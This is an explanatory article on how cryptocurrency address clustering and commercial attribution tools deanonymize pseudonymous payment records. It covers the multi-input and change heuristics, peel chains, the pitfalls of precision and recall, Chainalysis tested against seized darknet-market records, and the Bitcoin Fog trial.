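# How much machine learning adds to the deanonymization of pseudonymous financial records

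## What a pseudonymous financial record shows, and what naming its owner takes

A pseudonymous financial record lists payments under a code instead of a name. The best-known examples are the public ledgers of cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin and Ethereum, where anyone can download every payment since the currency began. Card and bank data also qualify when a company removes the names before sharing them, because each customer's purchases usually stay grouped under one constant number. Deanonymization means finding the owner behind the code. Investigators have long done this with hand-written rules, purchased labels and ordinary detective work. Newer tools include machine learning, in which a program fits its decision rule to data, and language-model agents, which search and reason over several steps without a person directing each one. How much these newer tools add bears directly on the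 fear that AI will make mass surveillance cheap.

Card files and public ledgers pose different problems for someone trying to name a record's owner. A bank already groups each customer's purchases and can look up the name, but outsiders see the file only if the bank shares or loses it. Anyone can read the payments on a public ledger, but one person may spread them over hundreds of codes, and nobody holds a master list of names.

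### How Bitcoin and Ethereum record a payment

On a public ledger, the pseudonym is an address, a string of characters under which people send and receive money. A Bitcoin address is a short fingerprint of a cryptographic public key, and whoever holds the matching private key can spend what the address has received. Users can create as many addresses as they like (*Shedding Light on Complex Bitcoin Mixer Transactions*, 2026), and wallet software creates them automatically.

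A Bitcoin transaction consists of inputs and outputs. Each output gives an amount and the address that receives it. Each input refers to an output of an earlier transaction and spends it. A transaction spends its inputs completely, so a payer whose inputs exceed the price usually adds a change output, which returns the surplus to the payer, often at a new address.

Suppose Alice owes a shop 0.6 bitcoin and her wallet holds 0.5 at address A and 0.3 at address B (the numbers are invented). The ledger entry looks like this:

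| Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|
| 0.5 from address A | 0.6 to address C |
| 0.3 from address B | 0.1995 to address D |

The missing 0.0005 is the fee for the miner, the network participant who adds the transaction to the ledger.

An observer sees four addresses, the amounts and the approximate time. A and B probably have the same owner, because the transaction spends from both; this inference is called the multi-input heuristic. D is probably the change, because the amount at C is round, and if the 0.1995 at D had been the payment, Alice could have covered it from B alone. If both guesses are right, A, B and D form a cluster, a set of addresses judged to have one owner.

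Either guess can be wrong. A and B could belong to two flatmates splitting a bill, or to strangers using a CoinJoin, a transaction in which several people spend together to defeat this kind of reasoning. Some wallets combine small amounts for tidiness, which invalidates the argument about D. Alice could also own C if she was moving money between two of her own wallets. The entry contains no name, country or description of goods. It does not show whose money moved either, since an exchange (a company that swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money) often holds the keys for its customers.

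*Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper in which Nakamoto proposed the currency, compares the public record to a stock exchange's tape, which gives the time and size of trades but not the parties. Nakamoto advised using a new key pair for every transaction, but conceded that transactions with several inputs would still link some addresses, so naming the owner of one could expose the others. If Alice once posted address B on a forum under her own name, a reader who trusts both guesses can assign A and D to her, along with whatever she later buys using D.

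Many users ignored the advice about new keys. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering*, Harrigan and Fretter (2016) examined roughly the first seven years of Bitcoin and found considerable address reuse and many avoidable merges of address clusters.

Ethereum users normally reuse addresses, because an address identifies an account with a running balance, much like a bank account. *Ethereum accounts*, a documentation page on ethereum.org, distinguishes accounts that a person controls with a private key from contract accounts, which run on program code and have no private key. *Tutela* (2022), which presents a tool for checking one's own exposure on Ethereum, gives the example of a user with three ether (Ethereum's currency) who makes a purchase and has one left. The user must send from the same address again to spend that last ether. An onlooker can therefore see the account's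 whole history, its counterparties and the hours when its owner is active.

Users can create more accounts for free but tend to keep only a handful, according to *Blockchain is Watching You* (2020), which for this reason rates account-based currencies as worse for privacy than Bitcoin's design. An observer can easily read the history of one account. But a basic Ethereum payment has a single sender and a single receiver, so two accounts never spend together the way A and B did, and the observer needs some other clue to link a person's accounts.

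### Four tasks that share one name

Researchers use "deanonymization" for at least four different jobs, and a good result on one of them may say little about the others.

Grouping collects addresses that appear to share an owner into a cluster, which may never be linked to a name. When Harrigan and Fretter mapped the main flows between the largest clusters of Bitcoin's first five years, public information did not readily identify all of them. A cluster may also have more than one owner. *Retrospective Analysis of Team-Following Trading Profitability in Pumpfun Meme Coins* (2026), a study of accounts that appear to trade together, uses the word "team" only for a candidate group, because a common service or intermediary can connect unrelated people.

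Attribution links an address or a cluster to a name, usually that of a service such as an exchange, a gambling site or a darknet market. One method is to become a customer. *SoK* (Deuber, Ronge and Rückert, 2022), a review of the assumptions behind cryptocurrency tracing, describes how the operator of the website WalletExplorer registered with services and transacted with them. This revealed some of each service's addresses, and clustering extended the label to the rest. Naming services can reveal a lot because they handle so many transactions. Harrigan and Fretter counted 1,955 clusters with at least 1,000 but fewer than 10 million addresses. Those clusters held 16 percent of all addresses and accounted for 23 percent of all transaction outputs and 18 percent of inputs. Anyone who can name them knows one side of many payments, though the customer on the other side may remain unidentified.

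Classification programs label an account as a type, such as an exchange, a miner or a likely scam, based on how it behaves. This is easily confused with identifying the owner. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), defines deanonymization as finding the source of a transaction, either as a real-world identity or as a network identifier such as an IP address (the number of an internet connection). But it also includes work that sorts accounts into categories, and many papers that use graph neural networks, which are learned models that describe each account partly through the accounts it traded with. A correct label of "exchange" narrows the possibilities but doesn't identify the particular exchange or a person. An IP address doesn't identify a person either until an internet provider matches it to a subscriber.

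Most readers will take "deanonymization" to mean naming a person. Deuber, Ronge and Rückert exclude that from their definition, which covers clustering and picking the true payer or payee out of a set of candidates. They call finding the entity that controls an address "re-identification". Under their usage, a paper can report a successful deanonymization without naming anyone.

### Where the name comes from

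The ledger has no field for a name, so the name must come from outside. In criminal cases the most important source is probably the exchange. Laws against money laundering require exchanges to check and record who their customers are, a duty known as "know your customer". Deuber, Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *Argumentation Schemes for Blockchain Deanonymization*, set out a typical investigation:

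1. Police seize a darknet market and recover the wallet that presumably paid its operator.
2. They trace those payments to a wallet on the operator's own machine.
3. The operator has sent money on to an exchange by way of a mixer, a service that pools many users' coins to hide which deposit belongs to which withdrawal. The analysts nevertheless find a link to an account at the exchange.
4. The exchange hands over the customer's details on request.
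5. Electronic surveillance and a search of the suspect's premises follow.

Police get a name only by requesting it from the exchange. They use the earlier analysis to decide which exchange to ask and about which account. If that analysis is wrong, the exchange will still give them a real name, but of the wrong person.

The investigation of Wall Street Market, once among the largest darknet markets, was similar. According to Deuber, Ronge and Rückert, the US Postal Service analysed the Bitcoin ledger with commercial software and used the results to ask a payment processor for the personal data behind one transaction.

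The power to name people therefore depends largely on access to these records, and access is uneven. Under German law, an initial suspicion is enough for a request to an exchange. In the United States, such a request can be exempt from the Fourth Amendment's requirement of probable cause because the customer has already given the information to a third party. Stalkers, journalists and rival companies can't make such requests, so they depend on leaks of customer data, the owner's own disclosures (a donation address on a profile page, a boast about a trade), or off-chain cues, such as a date and an amount that they can match to a ledger entry. Allen and colleagues note that most public research on AI-based deanonymization deals with on-chain behaviour and network signals, and much less with users' dealings with centralized companies. The published tests therefore mostly cover the steps before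 the owner is identified.

### Scoring a method

Scoring any of these methods requires ground truth, meaning records that show who really controlled an address. In an invented data set of 10,000 addresses, 100 belong to a certain shop according to the ground truth. A method attributes 80 addresses to the shop, 60 correctly and 20 incorrectly.

- Precision is the share of the method's picks that are correct: 60 of 80, or 75 percent.
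- Recall is the share of the shop's addresses that the method found: 60 of 100, or 60 percent.
- The false-positive rate is the share of other people's addresses that the method wrongly gave to the shop: 20 of 9,900, or about 0.2 percent.

A quarter of the picks are wrong even though the false-positive rate is only 0.2 percent, and that share grows as the search widens. If the same method, with the same recall and false-positive rate, searches a million addresses of which the shop still owns only 100, it still returns 60 correct addresses, but also about 2,020 wrong ones. Precision falls below 3 percent only because true matches are a smaller share of the addresses searched.

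Some tasks call for another measure, the anonymity set, which contains every candidate that fits what the observer knows. Suppose a customer mentions having paid this shop on a Tuesday, and twelve payers fit. The anonymity set then has twelve members, and a random guess is right one time in twelve. If the customer adds that it was late in the evening, perhaps two remain. A set of one identifies the customer only if what the customer said was accurate and the payment is in the data.

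Incomplete ground truth can inflate a method's measured precision. Suppose the tester knows the true owners of only 5 of the 20 wrong addresses and leaves the other 15 out of the count. Measured precision rises to 60 of 65, or 92 percent. *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering* (Müller, Elsner and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of this problem in real data. The clusters looked strong when the test counted only addresses with a known owner, but considerably weaker when it covered the full clusters, including unlabelled addresses.

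### Who holds the answers

Ground truth is scarce because the people who have it seldom want to publish it. An exchange knows its own addresses and its customers, but has commercial and legal reasons to keep both private. Tracing companies sell their labels. Private owners know what they control, but many use a pseudonym because they don't want to be identified. Ground truth also becomes outdated. Deuber, Ronge and Rückert point out that testing an assumption about user behaviour requires data from the time of the transaction, since habits change.

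Researchers have got around this in a few ways. Müller and colleagues obtained lists of addresses that European crypto companies had to report by law. Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg (2025), in *Ghost Clusters*, used records from three illicit services that police had seized. Others use substitutes, and some acknowledge the limitations. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021), an influential study of change outputs, describes its results as limited by the lack of manually collected and validated ground truth, and calls its analysis a first step. Both sets of real records come from services, so high scores on them are stronger evidence about finding exchanges and markets than about finding private individuals, who make fewer payments and leave less data.

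The useful measure of a learned method is therefore its gain over the best simple method on the same data. A recall of 66 percent means little alone, since a plain rule might reach 60 percent on the same addresses. In the shop example, a model that found 66 of the 100 addresses with 22 mistakes would match the rule's precision of 75 percent and gain six addresses.

Holding precision fixed matters because almost any learned model can be tuned to make fewer errors of one kind and more of the other. *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) rebuilds an earlier method in which a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) combines the results of 26 hand-written rules about which output is the change. For clustering, the rebuilt version accepts an address as change only when the predicted probability exceeds 0.99. A lower threshold would find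 more change addresses but also wrongly merge more addresses that belong to different owners. The method also shows that rules and learning are not sharply separate, since the forest learns only how much weight to give the hand-written rules. A newer model should have to beat this combination without extra labels or outside facts that the simpler method did not have.

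## Hand-written clustering rules tested against known owners

### From shared spending to clusters

The multi-input heuristic assigns all the addresses a Bitcoin transaction spends from to one owner. The transaction needs a valid signature for each of those addresses, so the people who made it must hold all the private keys between them. People seldom share a key that controls their money, so usually a single person or company holds them all. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019) rates it the safest and most effective clustering heuristic.

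The links are transitive. If one transaction spends from addresses A and B, and another spends from B and C a year later, the rule puts all three in one cluster, although A and C never appear together. A program that applies the rule to the whole ledger starts with every address in its own cluster. For each transaction, it merges the clusters that contain the input addresses, and it never splits a cluster afterwards.

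Several researchers had used the rule by 2013, but later studies follow the approach of Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues (2013) in *A Fistful of Bitcoins*. They opened accounts with exchanges, gambled, and bought things such as coffee and a used CD. They learned who controlled 1,070 addresses from these 344 transactions and, like the operator of WalletExplorer, extended each name to the whole cluster.

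The ledger of April 2013 held about 12 million addresses. The multi-input rule grouped them into 5.6 million clusters, and a second rule, for change, reduced that to 3.4 million. Meiklejohn and colleagues could name only 2,197 of those clusters, less than a tenth of a percent. But these contained over 1.8 million addresses, about 15 percent of the total, because they included the large clusters of big services. In this work, the "owner" of an address is whoever is expected to sign for it, so a wallet service counts as the owner of its addresses even though the money belongs to its customers.

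The rule also cannot link addresses when a transaction has a single input. Gong, Chow and Yiu (2025), in *Improved Bitcoin simulation model and address heuristic method*, sorted every Bitcoin transaction up to the end of 2023 by its number of inputs and outputs. Transactions with one input and several outputs made up 58.74 percent, and those with one input and one output made up 16.01 percent. So in about three quarters of all transactions, an observer has to work out which output is the change to link any addresses.

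### Finding the change

Nothing in the Bitcoin protocol marks an output as change. The rule of Meiklejohn and colleagues relies on a habit of wallet software, which creates a new address for the change and never uses it again. The owner may not even know the address, and so is unlikely to give it to anyone else. An output counts as change if four conditions hold:

1. Its address has never appeared on the ledger before.
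2. No other output of the transaction goes to a new address.
3. No output returns to one of the input addresses, as happens with wallets that send change back where it came from.
4. The transaction is not one that creates new coins for a miner.

In the earlier example, Alice paid a shop at address C and her change went to D. The rule correctly picks D as the change address if the shop has used C before. If the shop creates a new address for every customer, both outputs are new and the rule gives no answer. The dangerous case is when C is new but Alice's wallet returns her change to an old address, because the rule then takes C for the change address and assigns it to Alice.

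*How to Peel a Million* (Kappos, Yousaf and colleagues, 2022) compares three variants of the four conditions above. Androulaki and colleagues required exactly two outputs, only one of them new. Goldfeder and colleagues kept all four conditions and excluded CoinJoins. Ermilov and colleagues added a requirement that the change amount have at least four decimal places, which is similar to the round-number clue in Alice's payment.

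Meiklejohn and colleagues had no list of true owners to test their rule against, so they counted an error whenever an address the rule had labelled as one-time change later received another payment. By this measure, 13 percent of the labels were wrong at first. Many of the apparent errors came from Satoshi Dice, a betting site that paid winnings back to the address the stake came from, and excluding them lowered the rate to 1 percent. Waiting a week before labelling an address cut the rate to 0.17 percent.

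That figure is probably too low, because the check detects a mistake only if the mislabelled address receives money again. It would miss mislabelled addresses belonging to a shop that never reuses them.

### When one wrong link fuses two clusters

Even at 0.17 percent, the clustering wrongly put Mt. Gox (an exchange), Instawallet (a wallet service), BitPay (a payment processor) and the drug market Silk Road in a single group of 1.6 million addresses. This failure is called cluster collapse. Links are transitive, so after one wrong link between two large clusters, every address in one is treated as having the same owner as every address in the other.

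In a hypothetical example, two services have error-free clusters of 1,000 and 2,000 addresses. Together, the clusters contain about 2.5 million pairs of addresses. A single wrong link between them merges the clusters, which adds 2 million false pairs and reduces pairwise precision from 100 to 56 percent. The error rate per link is therefore a poor measure of cluster quality, which depends on which clusters the wrong links join.

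Meiklejohn and colleagues traced the collapse to two patterns. Some wallets used the same change address twice within a short time, and if the second payment went to a new address, the rule mistook that address for the change address. Other wallets switched between returning change to the input address and sending it elsewhere, which caused the same error. The researchers made their program skip such transactions and removed a few other bad links manually. The final version labelled 3.5 million change addresses. They warned that the rule might need redesigning, or even discarding, if people's habits changed.

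The multi-input rule can also cause a collapse without CoinJoins. For a time, Mt. Gox let customers upload the private keys to their old addresses. Once the exchange spent from such an address together with its own, the rule attributed to Mt. Gox every other address the customer had ever spent alongside the uploaded one. Harrigan and Fretter found that a cluster of more than 10 million addresses had formed around Mt. Gox, and they had to exclude it from their statistics on cluster sizes.

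Given how easily this could happen, it's surprising that most of the ledger hasn't merged into one cluster. Harrigan and Fretter attribute this partly to the address reuse and needless merging described earlier, and partly to clusters growing in small steps. A merge typically adds a few small groups to at most one large cluster. In the last 30 million transactions they examined, at least 99 percent of the increases in cluster size were of a single address. Because two large clusters rarely merge, an early mistake tends to stay small, and a sudden merge of two large clusters is a warning sign. Harrigan and Fretter found that most of the 0.01 percent of transactions that caused the biggest jumps during Mt. Gox's lifetime spent money from the Mt. Gox cluster. An analyst could use such jumps to decide where to split a cluster again.

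The best early evidence on private users comes from a 2015 thesis by Jonas Nick, who exploited a flaw in lightweight wallet software to learn which addresses belonged together in 37,585 wallets. The multi-input rule alone linked 69.34 percent of the addresses on average. This figure measures recall, so it doesn't count any strangers' addresses that the rule may have added.

A service's design can also keep the rule from grouping all its addresses. Harrigan and Fretter note that Coinbase, already a large exchange and wallet provider, had no giant cluster that showed all its dealings with customers.

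### Following a chain of change

An observer who can recognize change can follow it from one payment to the next. For example, if a service holds 100 bitcoin at one address and pays a customer 2, the remaining 98 go to a new change address. The service then pays the next customer 3 from that address, leaving 95, and so on, in a sequence called a peel chain. If the observer identifies the change correctly at every step, the observer can attribute the whole series to one payer, even though no transaction spends from more than one of the addresses. Large services produce long peel chains because they use scripts to make their payments.

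An observer who mistakes a customer's address for the sender's change address will wrongly attribute that customer's payments to the sender, and then the payments of whoever the customer paid.

Kappos and colleagues tried to avoid following the wrong output by using the payer's habits. Wallet programs differ in settings such as the version number of a transaction, whether the sender may replace it with one that pays a higher fee, and whether it has a time lock. They also differ in the type of address they create and in whether they list the change first or last. The method starts from a cluster made by the multi-input rule and records its settings. It follows an output only if that output is in the cluster's usual position for change, has a type of address already seen in the cluster, and is later spent in a transaction with settings also seen there. It stops unless exactly one output qualifies.

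To test this, the researchers needed clusters already known to be true or false. The tracing company Chainalysis supplied 241 addresses whose clusters it had verified by hand, typically by asking the service concerned, and 20,016 CoinJoin transactions, whose clusters were false by definition. The researchers balanced the two groups by size and period, which left 60 true and 60 false clusters of 15 to 3,415 addresses each. In the process they discarded the 108 largest true clusters. None of the 120 clusters they kept represented an individual user.

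Kappos and colleagues first used peel chains to check existing clusters. For each cluster, they divided the number of separate chains by the number of transactions. A low value means that the transactions join up into a few long chains, as one would expect from a single payer. The average was 0.14 for the true clusters and 0.43 for the false ones. They could not turn this gap into an error rate because they didn't know which transactions in a false cluster belonged together. All the false clusters came from CoinJoins, so the test doesn't show whether peel chains would expose a collapse caused by uploaded keys or by a wrong change link.

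The second use was to enlarge the 60 true clusters by following their change forwards. Kappos and colleagues ran the older change rules the same way and counted an addition as false if Chainalysis had tagged it as belonging to some entity.

| Rule for picking the change | Transactions added per 100 already in the cluster | Share of additions counted as false |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly two outputs, one of them new | 93 | 64.19% |
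| The four conditions of 2013 | 80 | 51.64% |
| The same, without CoinJoins | 74 | 48.7% |
| Two outputs, one new, with an uneven amount | 29 | 12.7% |
| Payer's habits | 147 | 0.62% |
| Payer's habits, stricter version | 124 | 0.02% |

The new method found more transactions with far fewer known errors. The older rules did very badly partly because each was used to follow whole chains, where one mistake brings in many wrong transactions, and partly because Bitcoin had changed since 2013. The version of the 2013 rule tested here also lacked later precautions, such as the week's wait.

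The true error rate could be much higher than 0.02 percent, though, because Kappos and colleagues counted every untagged transaction as correct. They also designed the stricter version after looking at the first version's mistakes, then scored it on the same clusters. Its extra condition rejects a step if the addresses spent there belong to a larger cluster. Chainalysis is probably most likely to have tagged larger clusters, so the condition may remove a greater share of the detectable errors than of the undetectable ones. The first version's 0.62 percent is safer to quote, but it is also a minimum.

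An application to ransomware gives some independent evidence that the method is reliable. Kappos and colleagues collected addresses from a victims' help forum and used the method to expand 169 clusters belonging to 52 ransomware families. On average, the clusters more than tripled in size. Frequent errors might be expected to merge many families, but only Dharma and Phobos merged, and other payments between them are consistent with the same people running both.

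The method is less useful where habits don't differ. In one criminal case, investigators had linked a 2011 withdrawal from Mt. Gox to a deposit at Bitcoin Fog, a mixer. The method stopped one step forwards from the withdrawal because both outputs looked alike. Working backwards from the deposit, it reached the withdrawal after seven steps. But all transactions had the same settings in 2011, so a backward search could have continued indefinitely without detecting that the money had changed hands. Anyone can recreate this uniformity today by randomizing the settings, which is free but takes some skill.

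Kappos and colleagues also trained a random forest on the same kinds of features to distinguish the true clusters from the false ones. It classified 107 of the 120 clusters correctly, compared with 105 for an existing hand-written CoinJoin detector. The forest accepted fewer false clusters than the detector (6 versus 12) but rejected more true ones (7 versus 3).

### Addresses reported under legal duty

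The test by Kappos and colleagues used clusters that Chainalysis had already judged to be true or false, so it couldn't measure how often the multi-input rule produces a correct cluster. In 2025, Gong and colleagues wrote that nobody could yet establish a precise error rate for any clustering rule, so they built a simulator that records the owner of every address. A simulator gives exact scores, but those scores depend on how realistically its simulated users behave.

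In July 2026, Müller and colleagues used legally required address lists from European companies to score the rule on real services. They calculated nine measures.

On the reported addresses alone, the rule never merged two services, and it linked 71 percent of the pairs of addresses that belonged to the same service. On the full clusters, which included addresses that no company had reported, precision was 0.36 and recall 0.44. The rule failed almost completely for some services, and the 71 percent figure came mainly from one large service.

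An invented example with three services shows how both sets of numbers can be true. The "main cluster" is the cluster containing most of a service's reported addresses, and every reported address outside it is in a cluster by itself.

| Service | Reported addresses | Of these, in the main cluster | Unreported addresses in that cluster | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 100 | 85 | 15 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
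| Small | 10 | 3 | 12 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Smaller | 10 | 2 | 38 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Average | | | | 0.37 | 0.45 |

No cluster contains addresses from two of the services, so a test restricted to reported addresses finds no mergers. The large service has 4,950 possible pairs of addresses and the other two have 45 each. The rule links 3,574 of the 5,040 pairs, or 71 percent, and would score almost the same if it had found nothing at all for the two small services. Averaging over the services gives each of them equal weight and brings their failures into view. (The formulas behind the published figures may differ from this simple average.)

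Recall is low because companies that hold customers' money have good reason to keep it in separate wallets. In *Stablecoin Integration and Stress Transmission Through Crypto-Asset Service Providers*, Saggese, Sigmund and colleagues (2026) used a similar register of reported addresses to study twelve Austrian providers. These typically used "hot" wallets, connected to the internet, for daily business and "warm" or "cold" wallets for secure storage and large transfers. If two such wallets never fund the same transaction, the multi-input rule cannot link them, and an outsider could mistake transfers between them for payments to someone else. Transfers between a company's own wallets made up 41.1 percent of the volume in the Austrian data.

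The low precision is harder to interpret because an unreported address in a service's cluster isn't necessarily a mistake. It may belong to a customer or another business, in which case the rule was wrong, but the company may also have failed to report one of its own addresses. Saggese and colleagues found a few addresses missing from the register that Austrian providers probably controlled. Control can also be ambiguous. Kappos and colleagues describe "nested" services, which run their business through accounts at an exchange. The multi-input rule puts such a service and its exchange in the same cluster, which is correct if an analyst wants to know who holds the keys but wrong if they want to know which business a transaction was for.

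In the example, suppose the smallest service owned all 38 unreported addresses in its cluster. Its precision would rise from 0.05 to 1, and its recall from 0.20 to 0.83, since the cluster would then contain 40 of its 48 addresses. If the companies' reports are otherwise accurate, the true precision therefore lies between 0.36 and the perfect score on reported addresses alone. Saggese and colleagues regard their register as highly trustworthy and found few omissions. This suggests that forgotten addresses explain only a small part of the gap, although Müller and colleagues may not have used the same data.

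The full cluster matters most for police work, because an investigator who follows stolen money to an unlabelled address wants to know whether the service named on the cluster controls that address. A test on reported addresses leaves out such cases. Müller and colleagues advise prosecutors and judges to allow for these differences between services and measures when they use a cluster to justify suspicion, provisionally seize funds or prove a charge at trial.

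### What a learned model has to beat

A model that groups a service's addresses needs to beat the rule's precision of 0.36 and recall of 0.44 on the same companies, with unreported addresses treated the same way. If the model is scored only on labelled addresses, the comparison should be with the rule's much better results on those addresses, where it made no false mergers and found 71 percent of the pairs. The evaluation should also report results for each service, since a gain on one very large service could hide failures on the others.

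The 2013 rule is too weak a baseline for judging how much machine learning helps identify change. A hand-written method that follows the payer's habits found 50% more transactions than the best of the older rules, with a small fraction of the known errors. A learned model that uses the same technical settings has to outperform that method before any gain can be attributed to learning. The random forest from *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin*, described earlier, is a natural model to compare with it.

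There is hardly a baseline for private individuals. Nick's 69 percent is more than ten years old, comes from one kind of wallet, and has no accompanying precision figure.

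## Commercial attribution tested against seized records and in court

Investigators often buy clusters with names already attached instead of building their own. Chainalysis, the market leader, supplies them through its Reactor program. The company uses much more than the ledger to make its labels, so they could be far better than the results of the plain multi-input rule. However, it keeps part of its method secret. The best outside evidence on the labels' quality comes from the records of three seized criminal services and from a money-laundering case in Washington.

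### How a tracing company makes its labels

*Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial*, by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024), describes three kinds of evidence behind Reactor. The multi-input rule produces the basic clusters. Behavioural rules add addresses whose transactions follow a pattern specific to one service. Names come from off-chain sources such as leaked data, court documents and exchanges.

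According to Chainalysis' product page *Blockchain Intelligence*, some of the company's rules work for any wallet on a given ledger, while hundreds of others are tailored to how a particular service arranges its wallets. Suppose a mixer pays each withdrawal from a different address, never spends from two addresses at once, and always sets the same unusual fee. The multi-input rule would find no links, but an analyst who had made a few withdrawals could notice the fee and write a rule that collects every transaction with the same pattern. That rule would also catch strangers whose wallets happen to use the same fee, so it would need exceptions. According to a court document quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Reactor has such exceptions, called "kickouts", which are behaviours that stop the program from adding an address to a cluster.

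Analysts can find their first addresses by paying a service and watching where the money goes, as Meiklejohn and colleagues did, but a seized server gives them a full list at once. Chainalysis also relies on its customers, who it says validate its clusters every day and include many of the exchanges it labels. Mistakes about criminal mixers may well last longer than mistakes about exchanges, because an exchange will probably complain if Reactor assigns its addresses to a rival, and a mixer's operator won't.

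### Three seized services

Lubbertsen and colleagues first interviewed front-line investigators about how they trace cryptocurrency, so that the test would match real police work. They then compared Chainalysis's labels with seized records from the mixer BestMixer and two darknet markets, Hansa Market and Wall Street Market. Moen (2025) reports in *Chainalysis Blockchain Data Proven Highly Accurate by Independent Study*, a news item based on Chainalysis's announcement, that the seized servers gave the researchers every address each service had controlled. Miedema, Lubbertsen and colleagues had already used BestMixer's records to study the mixer's users in *Mixed Signals* (2023).

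The interviews led to three measures. Address overlap compares the company's list of addresses with the seized list. The other two concern the money flowing through the service and each address's role in it.

These measures can give very different results. For example, a hypothetical market gives each of its 1,000 customers a deposit address and sweeps all deposits to one central address before paying its sellers. A tool that labels only the central address finds 0.1 percent of the market's addresses but can trace almost all of its money. If the tool instead labels 900 deposit addresses and misses the central one, it finds about 90 percent of the addresses but can't trace whom the market pays. Lubbertsen and colleagues found that high coverage depended on attributing certain key addresses.

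Chainalysis had found between 24.54 and 94.85 percent of a service's addresses, depending on the service, with less than 0.5 percent false positives. Lubbertsen and colleagues call this range accuracy, but it measures recall. *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* (Marrinan, 2026) gives rounded figures for each service. The last two columns of the table below apply those figures to an imaginary service with 10,000 addresses.

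| Service | Addresses found | False positives | Addresses missed, out of 10,000 | Addresses wrongly added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BestMixer | 25% | 0.01% | 7,500 | fewer than 1 |
| Hansa Market | 79% | 0.15% | 2,100 | about 12 |
| Wall Street Market | 95% | 0.11% | 500 | about 10 |

The last column follows Marrinan in treating false positives as a share of the addresses that Chainalysis assigned to the service. In the earlier shop example, the false-positive rate was a share of everyone else's addresses. If that definition applied here, a rate of 0.15 percent across even 10 million unrelated addresses would mean that Chainalysis had wrongly assigned 15,000 addresses to Hansa, more than the imaginary service has in total. Lubbertsen and colleagues would hardly have called that "very few false positives", so Marrinan's reading is probably right.

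If so, precision was at least 99.85 percent for all three services. Müller and colleagues measured a precision of only 36 percent for the plain multi-input rule on full clusters, but they tested different services and their address lists may have been incomplete.

Recall was much less consistent. BestMixer probably had the lowest recall because its business was hiding the links between payments. Coverage also changed over time, which could happen if a service changes its software and a rule written for the old pattern stops working, or if a tracing company adds labels long after the payments. Lubbertsen and colleagues also examined a second tracing company, and the comparison showed that the results are hard to generalize. A high score for Chainalysis on one market is therefore weak evidence about a competitor's labels, or about Chainalysis's own labels for another market.

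Chainalysis has publicized the more favorable figures. Moen reports that the company's announcement said it had found "up to 94.85%" of true addresses. On its product page, Chainalysis claims a false-positive rate of about 0.01 percent and 95 percent coverage of illicit addresses. By Marrinan's figures, no single service had both rates. Chainalysis had the 0.01 percent false-positive rate on BestMixer, where it missed three quarters of the addresses. It reached 95 percent coverage on Wall Street Market, where the share of wrong labels was about ten times higher, though still tiny.

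### Few wrong labels, many missing ones

A detective who finds the label "Hansa Market" on an address mainly needs the label to be correct, and in this test it nearly always was. An exchange that screens deposits also needs to know whether an unlabeled address is safe to accept. The lack of a label did little to rule out BestMixer, since three out of four of its addresses had none.

Marrinan attributes the gaps to the companies' caution. Their main customers are police forces, who need evidence that will stand up in court, so the leading companies aim for an accuracy of at least 99 percent and leave out links that don't meet that standard. They also hold data that never appear in the product but can help an investigation. A test of the product may therefore understate what a police force can learn by asking the company directly.

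Missing labels also distort estimates of crime. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised the company's estimate of illicit payments in 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion, one year after the company first published it. Much of the increase came from newly identified groups, such as vendors operating through Huione, whose payments were already on the public ledger.

Lubbertsen and colleagues call Chainalysis's attribution a "reliable lower bound", which seems fair. Someone who adds up the payments to labelled addresses can be confident that the service received at least about that much. The true total might be slightly or several times higher, and the labels alone don't show which.

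### The dispute over Bitcoin Fog

In *United States v. Sterlingov*, prosecutors accused Roman Sterlingov of running the mixer Bitcoin Fog and laundering $400 million through it. Government experts used Reactor to assign more than 900,000 addresses to the mixer and traced payments to and from Sterlingov and several darknet markets.

*When Blockchain Analytics Meet the Daubert Test*, an article by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, explains that earlier American rulings on blockchain analysis had dealt with search warrants, which require only probable cause. Expert testimony at a trial has to pass the *Daubert* test, named after a Supreme Court decision. The judge considers whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, whether it has a known error rate, and whether the relevant scientists accept it.

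The defence called Reactor "junk science" and argued that it had not been peer reviewed and had no known error rate. At a hearing in 2023, Chainalysis's own witness, Elizabeth Bisbee, said that she could not provide a statistical error rate and that the company judged accuracy by customer feedback, according to an opinion piece on Cryptonewz (2023). Marrinan writes that CipherTrace, a rival tracing company, claimed blockchain forensics was more of an art than a science.

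The behavioural rules were the weakest point in the government's case for Reactor. Academics had studied the multi-input rule for years, and anyone with enough time can check its clusters against the public ledger. The behavioural rules are proprietary to Chainalysis. Bisbee's report described them to the defence and its experts, but a more detailed account set out exactly how the program implements and weighs each rule and what the kickouts are. The Volokh Conspiracy quotes the reasoning that people who knew these details could easily change their conduct to avoid detection. This is plausible, but secrecy also makes it harder for independent researchers to find mistakes. Chainalysis also resisted requests for its source code, according to Accounting Today's *Wall Street-Backed Crypto Tracer Under Attack Ahead of Trial*.

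According to Ballard Spahr's summary, the prosecution answered with testimony from Luke Scholl, an FBI analyst who had used Reactor since 2016. He testified that when investigators subpoenaed exchanges, the exchanges' records consistently matched Chainalysis's labels. This is good evidence that the labels for exchanges are precise. It provides little evidence about recall, because investigators have no reason to subpoena an exchange about an address that no one has linked to it. It is also weaker evidence about mixers, whose operators don't answer subpoenas.

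A cooperating defendant, whose identity remained confidential, had reviewed a set of clustered addresses and found 99.9146 percent of them correct, or about one error in 1,170. This is a measured error rate, but it comes from one person's review. The government had also made undercover payments to Bitcoin Fog. Reactor attributed the addresses correctly, which Scholl confirmed by tracing the payments manually. Sterlingov acknowledged in pretrial testimony that Reactor had correctly linked Bitcoin Fog to his accounts. The payments and the testimony concern Bitcoin Fog itself, but they can cover only a small part of a cluster with 900,000 addresses. Bisbee also said that Reactor's clusters tended to be too small, because the company preferred to leave out doubtful addresses.

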